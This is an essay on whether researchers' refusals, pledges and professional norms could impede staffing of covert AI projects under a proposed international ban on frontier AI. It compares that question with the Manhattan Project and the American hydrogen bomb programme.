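# Scientists' refusals, pledges and professional norms as a barrier to staffing prohibited AI projects

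## Whom a secret AI project would have to hire

Some researchers and policy groups want laws and treaties to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, until someone can show that the next systems are safe. As in arms control, a state or company might accept such a ban in public and break it in secret. To do so, it would need skilled people, who can refuse to take part. Scientists have turned down weapons work on grounds of conscience since the 1940s, some alone and some in organised campaigns, and AI researchers have begun to do the same. But governments can still fill posts through high pay, appeals to patriotism and force, among other means, so it is unclear how much refusals would hinder a secret AI project.

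### What a ban would forbid

No such ban is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have written a full draft of one, with fifteen articles and commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could wipe out humanity. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

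The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs to build a model. It forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. The ceiling is low, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in little more than a day, if the work divided evenly among the chips.

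A limit on training alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve, so consumer machines might one day be enough to build something dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the companion site to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a 2017 paper whose algorithm made today's language models practical. The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training over scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

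Under the agreement, states must not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. The wording is broad enough to cover a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state must punish violations at home. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers who used to do restricted work and track who employs them. Whistleblowers get legal protection and an offer of asylum for themselves and their families.

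A *prohibited project* is AI development that such an agreement or a law forbids. It is also a *covert project* if it is kept secret from inspectors and rival states.

### Why a secret project worries both sides

A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. If America and China both paused, with no enforcement elsewhere, they think the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. MIRI, in a reply to objections, writes that when only some countries join, the cautious "slow down while the reckless race ahead". The same problem arises if a country joins and then cheats.

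Critics of a ban draw the opposite conclusion from that fact. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a response to the book, lists first among the dangers a "change of the winner", in which the ban fails to prevent superintelligence and only changes who reaches it first. Supporters propose inspection and enforcement in response. Both camps therefore need to know how hard a covert project would be to run and how long it would take.

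Estimates of how long a secret project would need differ enormously. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to jointly monitor nearly all AI chips and let the technology advance at an agreed pace. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports the group's view that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheater with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In its *Plan A* notes on further research, the group admits that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains quite unsure. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that companies and countries would accumulate chips and learn of powerful techniques they are forbidden to use, and that a single defector who used both could have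 superintelligence within a week. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal model of a pause between two powers, computing power also keeps growing while both sides comply, so a secret advance reaches the frozen frontier sooner and the other side has less time to react.

These numbers matter because a shortage of willing staff could badly hurt a project with ten years of work left but would hardly affect one that needs only a week.

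### Chips, algorithms, data and people

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, names computing power, algorithms and data as the main inputs to AI progress. Chips are the input that inspectors can most easily see and count. Even so, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that nobody can trace roughly a million chips to an owner, and concludes that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but not impossible to conceal.

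Algorithmic research is harder to monitor. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett, a MIRI colleague, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models using less computing power than eight H100s provide. A cluster that small is, for practical purposes, undetectable. But many ideas that work in small trials fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually want a larger cluster to test its ideas. Until then, the fewer chips it had, the more it would depend on its researchers' judgement.

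People are therefore one of the inputs a project needs, at least for now. The *talent pool* is everyone able to do the work, whether or not they are willing. Scher thinks the pool for frontier research plausibly numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds experts in chip design and chip fabrication. A state that had to make its own chips would need these experts, though one with a hidden stock could do without them for some years.

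The experts would need a larger support staff, including people who gather and prepare training data, technicians who build and run the data centre, buyers, guards, and officials who approve the spending. Few of these workers need rare skills, and a government could replace most of them quickly. They could still notice signs of prohibited work, and the whistleblower article in the draft agreement covers contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as researchers.

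Secret projects may not always depend on human experts. Companies are working towards automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI. Scher writes that most of this work needs both experts and computing power until AI reaches that point, after which it needs only computing power. A covert project that had copied such a system would not have to recruit it in the ordinary sense. Any remaining protection from refusals would then depend on technicians, guards and officials.

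### Three likely violators

Scher has three kinds of violator in mind, and their hiring problems have little in common.

The most formidable kind of secret project is one run by a state. Scher describes something like a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and hidden data centres, which inspectors may not suspect exists. Such a project has public money, can appeal to national survival, and may be able to compel scientists to work on it. But it has to recruit people who already work somewhere else, and their colleagues may wonder where they went. Refusal would matter most here if it worked, but a state also has the strongest means of overcoming it.

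A known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, already employs the people it would need for a secret project, so recruitment would hardly matter. Scher regards such firms as generally law-abiding and expects them to accept monitoring. If one did cheat, it would have to keep its staff working on something they knew to be illegal while auditors were stationed on site. Employees who refused would resign or report the project from inside.

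The last kind is rogue academics and other small groups, who may have ideological motives. Scher expects them to progress slowly, or through some new approach to AI that needs little hardware, if they progress at all. They have already decided to take part, so their own consciences won't stop them. Other people's refusals could deny them collaborators, which would hurt a programme that needs many contributors but not one that three people with a good idea could carry out alone.

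### What a refusal could do

If enough qualified people refuse to join, some posts stay empty and the work takes longer. The delay depends largely on how many suitable candidates remain, because a recruiter who can quickly approach someone else loses only a few weeks. Refusals also raise hiring costs even when somebody eventually accepts, because people require extra pay, called a *wage premium*, to do work they object to. Policy can increase that premium. MIRI proposes that the coalition fund places in safer research for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for rogue states to hire.

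Refusals could lower the quality of a project's team even if it filled every post, because ability in this field is unevenly spread. MIRI warns that if even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside the agreement, programmes there would gain disproportionately. By the same reasoning, losing a few such people might hurt a project more than losing a hundred others. Those who accept will also tend to be the least worried about the dangers, so refusals might make a project more reckless as well as slower.

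One person can be enough to expose a secret project. Every approach to a possible recruit tells that person that a project may exist, even if they refuse to join. Scher ranks whistleblowers, together with intelligence gathering, as probably the most effective means of finding covert projects. He suggests rewards modeled on those of the SEC, the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project. Stings would make it harder for real projects to recruit, because both honest and dishonest researchers would be wary of mysterious offers.

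Someone who turns down a job may still not report the offer, because they fear prison, feel loyal to the country that asked, or know too little to say anything useful. A careful recruiter would sound people out under a harmless pretext and approach only those likely to agree. Once they joined, the project would use *compartmentalisation*, giving each worker only the information their own task needs, so that few know the project's purpose. Workers who don't know the purpose can't object to it or report it. Hiding it should be easy with electricians but harder with the researchers who plan a large training run, though the exemption for medical and other narrow applications would provide a ready cover story.

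Inspectors could look for missing researchers as well as wait for informants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes tracking researchers' location and affiliation to check that they have not joined a secret project. Article IX in the version of the draft treaty on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise extends monitoring from researchers' employment to their whereabouts. A covert project would then have to leave its recruits in their old jobs or explain their disappearance. Such tracking is intrusive, however, and the government best placed to do it might be the one recruiting researchers for the secret project.

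### Refusal, pledge, norm and law

*Refusal* here means declining to join a project, or leaving it, on grounds of conscience or principle. It doesn't include turning down an offer because the salary is poor or only because of a fear of arrest. The project lacks a researcher in every case, but more money would win over someone who objected to the salary, and a promise of immunity might win over someone who feared arrest.

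A *pledge* is a public promise not to do a kind of work, normally without legal force. It commits people before they receive an offer, shows others how many colleagues feel the same way, and gives recruiters a list of people to avoid. A *professional norm* is a shared expectation in a field about what its members do not do, and those who break it risk their reputations. Scher and colleagues point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA work that ruled out certain especially dangerous experiments. Norms are weaker against secret work because colleagues cannot shun someone for a job they don't know about.

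A legal ban would add state-enforced penalties and probably strengthen the norm as well. Scher expects banned research to become heavily stigmatised and guesses informally that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. Scher and colleagues reason that most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens", which seems right for staff at a company or university. The argument is weaker for a secret state programme, because the government that ought to prosecute is the employer. It can tell recruits that the work is lawful, secretly authorised, or necessary because the other side is cheating. MIRI answers that researchers should know they risk arrest by other member states, but that threat would deter only people who expect to travel or expect the secret to come out.

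### Two expectations

Refusal is likely to be a serious barrier. The experts are few and hard to replace, and some of them already fear what they are building. Under a ban, the law and professional opinion would support that fear, and a covert project would have to approach many people, any of whom could expose it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Barnett and Scher, calls human expertise "a critical node" and suggests steering key researchers towards safer work, but notes that there has been very little research on controls other than chip controls.

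The opposite view is that the project would fill its posts anyway, and that refusals would mostly change who took them. It needs only enough capable people who are willing, persuaded, well paid or afraid, and they can be a minority of the profession. Secrecy protects them from their colleagues' disapproval, and compartmentalisation means many of them never have to face the moral question.

Past weapons programmes can help decide between the two. Somebody nearly always objected, so the useful evidence is whether the work then ran late, whether less capable people filled the vacancies, and whether those who refused told anyone outside the programme.

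## The atomic bomb project: who refused, who left and who stayed

The American-led Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with help from Britain and Canada. It depended on physicists whose knowledge few others had, and several of them refused to join. No law or treaty forbade the work, and most of the scientists who joined believed they were racing Nazi Germany to build the bomb. Refusing on grounds of conscience was therefore harder than it would be in a peacetime AI project that broke a ban, which partly explains why so few refused.

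### Those who declined to join

Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent, fled Germany for Sweden in 1938. Soon afterwards she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that a uranium nucleus could split in two, a process they named fission. When Britain invited her to join the physicists it was sending to the Manhattan Project, she answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb." Watkins (2011), in *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb*, recalls that she had been an X-ray technician in the First World War and saw its casualties on both sides. The National Park Service, in *Women of the Manhattan Project*, dates the invitation to 1942, but the British team did not leave until 1943, so 1943 seems more likely. Frisch went with the team to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb.

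Franco Rasetti, an Italian experimentalist, had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on the discovery that slowed-down neutrons set off far more nuclear reactions. After he moved to Laval University in Quebec, a British-led group setting up a nuclear laboratory in Montreal offered him a prominent post at a very attractive salary. The salary did not sway him, and he refused even though wartime Canada classed him as an enemy alien and he had good reason to seem cooperative. Saverio Braccini, who co-wrote a book about him, dates the refusal to September 1942 in uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, while Physics Today's *Franco Rasetti* dates it to early 1943. The Physics Today profile also mentions his dislike of large, controlled enterprises, so he might have been unhappy in Montreal regardless of any objection to the bomb.

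Volney Wilson, a pacifist at the University of Chicago, refused to join the project and then changed his mind. In 1940 the physicist Arthur Compton asked him whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Wilson reported that it could, said he wanted nothing to do with such a project, and left for radar work at MIT, which he regarded as defensive. By the end of 1941, less than two years later, the course of the war and Compton's urging had persuaded him that he had a duty to help. According to *Obituary of Volney Colvin Wilson* (Schrader, 2006), he led the team that built the control and safety systems for the first reactor, and later worked on the timing of the plutonium bomb's implosion.

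Isidor Rabi turned down J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, who wanted him as associate director, but he visited the laboratory as a consultant. Rabi was already helping to run the radar laboratory at MIT, and Lamperti (2012), in *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, thinks his main reason may have been that radar mattered more to beating Germany. "We could lose it with insufficient radar," Rabi said of the war. His wife also did not want to move, and they thought Los Alamos would be bad for their children. He had disliked bombing since 1933, when he saw pictures of a Japanese raid on a suburb of Shanghai, though he admitted minding less when the targets were Nazis. In 1949 he opposed the hydrogen bomb, as did Fermi and Oppenheimer, but his wartime refusal was partial at most, because conscience was only one of his reasons.

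Watkins also names Max Born, a German refugee in Edinburgh who turned down the British bomb project, and Leon Katz, who improved the accuracy of American naval guns but would not work on the bomb. Katz, Rabi and Volney Wilson all had other war work to go to. Someone with an acceptable alternative gives up much less by refusing, which is part of the case for MIRI's proposal to pay for places in safer research.

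### Rotblat's year at Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the project and later left it. In 1939, when he first saw that a bomb might be possible, he asked his old teacher in Warsaw whether he should work on one. The teacher said that he would not, but that Rotblat must decide for himself. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat concluded that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he began experiments in Liverpool under James Chadwick. He told this story to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Nuclear Museum).

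The Americans required members of the British team to be British subjects. Rotblat would not give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, made an exception, and Rotblat reached Los Alamos in January 1944. His job was to measure the gamma rays from fission.

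Rotblat began to doubt the work almost at once. The scale of the American effort convinced him that Germany could hardly be doing the same while fighting a war. In March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then tying down the German army in the east. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr talked to Rotblat about the arms race that might follow. Yet Rotblat kept working for months. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut.

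Rotblat decided to leave because Chadwick told him that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. Rotblat told Sherwin that he heard this in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because Alsos, the Allied mission that investigated German nuclear research, obtained its direct evidence only later, but Rotblat was certain of the date.

Leaving Los Alamos was harder than resigning from a university. Chadwick warned that Rotblat's departure would cause trouble with the Americans, and the security officers, not Oppenheimer, had to release him. Captain Peer de Silva, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, had a thick file on Rotblat. Agents who had followed him for months believed that he planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against the security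 rules. The agents had recorded meetings on dates when he could prove that he was elsewhere, and de Silva conceded that the file was worthless.

De Silva still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. A 2005 piece in the New York Review of Books, by someone who had corresponded with Rotblat, reports that security officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, which was true but not the full reason. A box of research notes and letters vanished from the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain without it on Christmas Eve. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, an accusation of spying kept him out of the United States until 1964.

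The order to keep quiet worked well. Rotblat had belonged to Robert Wilson's group at Los Alamos. Some 25 years after the bomb test, Wilson wrote that one might have expected at least one scientist to leave when Germany was defeated, and that he regretted not having done so himself. Lamperti notes that Wilson did not know Rotblat had done so. An open resignation might have made others think about their own position, but Rotblat's colleagues thought he was going home to be nearer his family.

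Most of this account comes from Rotblat, four decades afterwards. His biographer Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than Rotblat's published account, though "no less noble". Chadwick thought British physics would clearly benefit from having Rotblat back in Liverpool, since nobody then in England had wider experience with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Rotblat's conscience, his worry about his wife and his employer's plans may all have been reasons for him to leave.

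Many accounts call Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The claim doesn't cover people such as Meitner, who never joined, and it is hard to prove even for those who left. *Retrospective*, John Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, limits it to scientists who left once it was clear that Germany would fail, and The New York Review of Books qualifies it with "as far as I know". If security officers also made other objectors give family reasons, the records would not show why they left. The project's secrecy makes it hard to establish more than that Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for moral reasons.

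### Why his colleagues stayed

Many of the scientists had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, so one would expect more of them to have left when the German threat ended. Rotblat discussed why they stayed in a 1985 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Nuclear Museum reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. The most common reason he heard was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". These scientists wanted to see whether their years of calculations were correct, and they put off debating the bomb's use until after the test. Others thought the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that leaving would damage their careers.

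Rotblat thought that all of these scientists had a social conscience and that they were a minority. He believed most of the rest had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is one man's impression, based on conversations before he announced his departure and long afterwards. If he was right, most of the talent pool was never likely to refuse, however the war in Europe went.

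Some physicists' recollections suggest that they stayed because they never stopped to ask whether they should. Robert Wilson recalled that nobody slowed down after Germany surrendered, and that stopping "was not in the air". *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Richard Feynman told the BBC near the end of his life that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined. Wilson had, however, organised meetings at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer came to most of them and argued that the work should go on even if Germany lost, because the world had to see the weapon before it would control it, and Wilson let himself be persuaded.

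Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had more time to think because their main work was finished by 1944. The Army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones held seminars anyway. In June 1945, a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. In July, 70 scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and let it respond before any atomic attack. The petition never reached Truman. By the time these scientists objected to how the government would use the bomb, they had already helped make it possible and had little work left to withhold.

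### What the other workers knew

Seven scientists named here refused to work on the Manhattan Project or left it, though one of them later joined and another stayed on as a consultant. The fairest comparison is with the scientists who knew they were working on a bomb. There were hundreds of them at Los Alamos alone, and only one left there on moral grounds. The project employed around 130,000 people at its peak, but most of them did not know its purpose. They built and ran the huge plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state, which made uranium and plutonium, and few of them learned what the product was for until the news of Hiroshima.

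Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation even among the scientists. Oppenheimer and others insisted that science could not work that way, and they won considerable openness inside Los Alamos. Lamperti judges that the bomb would have come later if Groves had got his way. So a project that hides its purpose from its scientists avoids their objections, but it also makes it harder for them to help one another.

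Even trained researchers could join the outlying parts of the project without knowing its purpose. *Atomic Energy in Canada* describes how Philip Wallace, who was teaching mathematics at MIT in December 1942, received a letter from his former department head saying he was needed for an important wartime project in Montreal. The letter gave no clue to what the project was, but he went. The physicist Pierre Demers, who worked on reactors at the same laboratory, always maintained that he learned of its connection with the bomb only after Hiroshima, according to University Affairs' *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (2021). His claim is hard to check, and a nuclear physicist might have guessed. Rasetti, at least, understood the laboratory's offer well enough to turn it down.

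The project still leaked. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of the official history, reports more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Officials reprimanded employees who leaked and warned them about the Espionage Act, but the history attributes the secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the troops.

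The scientists who refused or left seem to have shared their colleagues' loyalty to the Allied war effort, or at least respected it. Meitner, Rasetti and Born are not known to have warned the public, and Rotblat kept his reasons to himself until after the war. The serious leaks came from scientists who joined. Born had urged his colleague Klaus Fuchs not to join the British nuclear team, but Fuchs did, went on to Los Alamos, and passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. A scientist who objects to a weapon may well still want their own side to win the war, and would be unlikely to tell the enemy about it. Scientists who refused to work on a prohibited AI project would probably be less discreet, especially if an international body offered informants protection and a reward.

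### Whether any refusal delayed the bomb

None of these refusals appears to have delayed the bomb. Rotblat left about seven months before the first test, and others carried on. Rasetti's absence from the Montreal laboratory could hardly have affected the bombs of 1945, because the laboratory was developing a reactor whose methods came into use only after the war. Volney Wilson changed his mind in time to work on the first reactor. Rabi kept advising Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer recruited other physicists from the radar laboratory. One of them, Robert Bacher, had earlier said that many at the laboratory thought it crazy to move people from radar to "this fool's project".

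Edward Teller, who had no moral objection, is the clearest case of a scientist being replaced. He wanted to work on the hydrogen bomb and declined to lead the group that would do the detailed calculations on implosion. His refusal of this key task caused trouble. The physicist Hans Bethe recalled, in an account by PBS, that the theoretical division was very short of people and had to bring in new scientists to do the work.

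The project also managed without some people who were willing to join. Army counter-intelligence kept out four of Oppenheimer's students because of their politics, although Oppenheimer and another senior physicist, Ernest Lawrence, wanted at least some of them. Lamperti thinks such security measures slowed the work. If so, the government's suspicion of scientists may have hindered the project more than scientists' moral objections did.

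The project could find replacements partly because it could draw on the rest of the Allied war effort. It took physicists from radar work, from Britain and from among the refugees from occupied Europe, and Lamperti argues that the loss of physicists from radar must have lengthened the war against Germany to some extent. A secret AI project might find it harder to borrow people this way. In 1942 a former professor could write that an important war project needed someone, and a university would grant leave without asking what the project was. In peacetime, under a ban, the same letter would look suspicious.

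Watkins points out that the bomb could never have been built if every scientist had refused, but admits that this may sound naive. Rotblat, more practically, believed that an early stand by Oppenheimer would have made a difference, according to Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*. Oppenheimer wanted the work to continue, but Rotblat's guess is reasonable. He remembered council meetings at which the leading scientists didn't understand what was going on until Oppenheimer summarized it, and a physicist with that much influence would have been far harder to replace than Rotblat was.

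## The hydrogen bomb: opposition from the leading physicists

In October 1949, Oppenheimer and seven other senior advisers urged the US government not to rush into building a hydrogen bomb, which nobody yet knew how to make. The proposed bomb, known as the "Super", would use an ordinary atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Teller had worked on it since 1942, and towards the end of the war Oppenheimer and Fermi also favoured pursuing it. But most of the scientists at Los Alamos went home after the war. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that only three senior physicists worked on the Super between 1947 and 1949, none of them for longer than eight months.

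The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years sooner than Los Alamos had assumed. Teller and two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, began lobbying for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to start such an effort.

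### What the General Advisory Committee recommended

The advisers, known as the General Advisory Committee (1949), met in Washington at the end of October. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and eight of the nine members attended, including Fermi, Rabi, Harvard president James Conant and Caltech president Lee DuBridge. The absent member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, had written that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

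The committee supported other work on nuclear weapons. It asked for more fissionable material and for battlefield atomic bombs, and it backed the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel added to make it more powerful. But no member would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super. Some of their reasons were technical. The bomb would need tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen that had to be made in reactors, and only a full test could show whether a design worked. Even so, they thought a concerted effort had "a better than even chance" of success within five years. They also thought a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb could not be confined to military targets, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted.

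The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge, signed a majority annex saying that the United States should never produce it. They argued that America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb and used it. They hoped that renouncing the weapon would set an example and put some limit on total war.

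Fermi and Rabi used stronger moral language but proposed a weaker commitment. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would very probably detect a test. Galison and Bernstein point out that the proposal made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, and that neither group explained why the United States would need the bomb if the Soviets had it.

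So far the scientists had only advised the government, and none had refused to do any work. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, noted in his diary that Rabi expected the government to go ahead anyway. In Lilienthal's summary, the "only question is who will be willing to join in it".

### Truman's decision and the physicists' protest

The five commissioners voted three to two against the bomb. The military chiefs replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have it and the United States not to. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met the three officials he had asked to study the question, approved the project within seven minutes, and announced it the same day. A poll at the time found 73% of Americans in favour and 18% against.

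Truman also ordered officials to release nothing further without his approval, and the commission barred its employees and consultants from discussing even unclassified technical information about the bomb. The public had learned of the debate in November, when a senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television, but the scientific advisers seem to have kept the secret.

Three days after the announcement, twelve prominent physicists, including Bethe, Victor Weisskopf, Samuel Allison and Frederick Seitz, issued a public protest at a meeting of the American Physical Society in New York. They called the bomb a means of exterminating whole populations and asked the United States to promise never to use it first. They did not promise to stay away from the project, a pledge that would have hindered recruiters.

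By then Truman had learned of Klaus Fuchs's spying. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have passed on anything useful about the Super, because so little was known about it when Fuchs left Los Alamos. But the case alarmed Congress and the military, and in March, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, Truman secretly ordered preparations to mass-produce it.

### Teller's search for physicists

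Teller had started recruiting before the committee met. On 10 October 1949 he gave Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, a list of 28 scientists to approach. Most were doctoral students, but Fermi was at the top. In March 1950 he published an appeal, "Back to the Laboratories", telling physicists that their "honeymoon with mesons" was over.

The best-known theorists mostly stayed away. Bradbury reported that month that Julian Schwinger of Harvard "won't come as things stand now", that Richard Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'", and that Herman Feshbach was doubtful. He thought Conant might be able to persuade Schwinger. He also wanted four young theorists from the Institute for Advanced Study, which Oppenheimer directed, and complained that Oppenheimer had so far been neutral. The leading opponents could therefore hinder recruitment just by not encouraging anyone to go.

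Teller also toured American universities and told congressional staff that he was "shocked at the icyness" of his younger colleagues. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's *Igniting the Light Elements* (1999), reports that many disliked the secrecy, the loyalty checks, the FBI and the politicians, and that some had moral objections to the bomb. Kenneth Ford, who joined the project at 24, gives a similar account in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015). He writes that most older physicists felt they had already done their part or that teaching and research mattered more, while others thought the bomb either unimportant or odious. Conscience thus explains only some of the refusals, and nobody seems to have counted how many.

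John Wheeler of Princeton was one of the few senior physicists to join the hydrogen bomb project. He was on sabbatical in Europe and did not want to go. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, Niels Bohr, who had talked to Rotblat about the dangers of an arms race, asked him whether Europe would be free of Soviet control without the atomic bomb. Wheeler then left for Los Alamos. Ford names only two other senior full-time recruits, Teller and Lothar Nordheim. In 1951 Wheeler set up a Princeton branch of the project, Matterhorn, because he thought physicists who would not move to New Mexico might work there. He wrote to Feynman, who was planning a year in Brazil, that he saw at least a 40% chance of war by September, but Feynman declined to join.

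Junior scientists were easier to find. The theoretical division at Los Alamos grew from 22 to 35 scientists during 1950, and the whole laboratory planned to hire about 400 people. Teller was not satisfied, and said that a dozen good scientists could be worth as much as the rest of the 400. "Sure we could use a Bethe or two," Bradbury said, "but they don't come by the dozen." The laboratory could fill its posts, but mostly with new PhDs.

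Secrecy made recruiting harder. John Manley, the laboratory's associate director, believed that good scientists would avoid the project as long as security rules kept them from knowing how far it had progressed, and Bradbury asked for a public statement on the real state of the work. Teller could at least advertise in a magazine and tour the universities, which a covert AI project could not do.

### Bethe's refusal and return

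Bethe had led the theoretical division during the war, and Teller badly wanted him back. Teller visited him at Cornell in October 1949, and for a time Bethe seriously considered returning full time. He then had a long talk with Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world afterwards would not be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided to stay out. On 14 February 1950 he wrote to Bradbury that developing the bomb was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that he would take no part in discussions of it. He added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

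War broke out in Korea that June, and Bethe began consulting on the Super the same summer. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (1989), an essay written in 1954, he recalled that he had hoped to prove nobody could build it. A convincing proof would have applied to the Soviet Union too and made both sides safer. He gave up this hope in the spring of 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked practical. From then on he helped in earnest, and he was at Los Alamos in early 1952 when the theorists ran into serious problems with the test device.

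The Korean War best explains why Bethe returned when he did, since he had said in advance that war might change his mind. The new design better explains why he went on to help the project succeed, because if Americans could build the bomb, the Soviets probably could too. Soviet progress alone had not been enough to move him. He already knew about the Soviet atomic test when he refused. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who favoured the bomb, hoped that parts of Fuchs's confession would "straighten Bethe out", but Galison and Bernstein find that the case did not change Bethe's position.

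Bethe wrote in 1954 that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". He thought Truman's announcement had left the Soviets no choice but to build the bomb themselves. If he was right, the government helped create the race that later led him to join the work. A state that broke an AI ban could likewise start a race that leads its own researchers to join.

Other opponents changed course too. Fermi and Rabi, the two men who had called the bomb evil in any light, both worked on it. Fermi was doing calculations for the project by the summer of 1950, and Rabi later consulted for Matterhorn. Oppenheimer supported the new design, which he described as "technically sweet".

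### Whether reluctance slowed the bomb

The United States exploded its first hydrogen device, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision and well within the five years the committee had thought likely. Mike weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon, but in March 1954 the Americans tested a bomb that an aircraft could carry.

Teller told a government hearing in 1954 that if Oppenheimer had given the hydrogen bomb his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and finished it about four years earlier. Strauss also blamed the delay on the project's unpopularity among physicists and its small staff. In a later interview, Teller recalled that Bradbury had been anxious not to get out of step with the best scientists.

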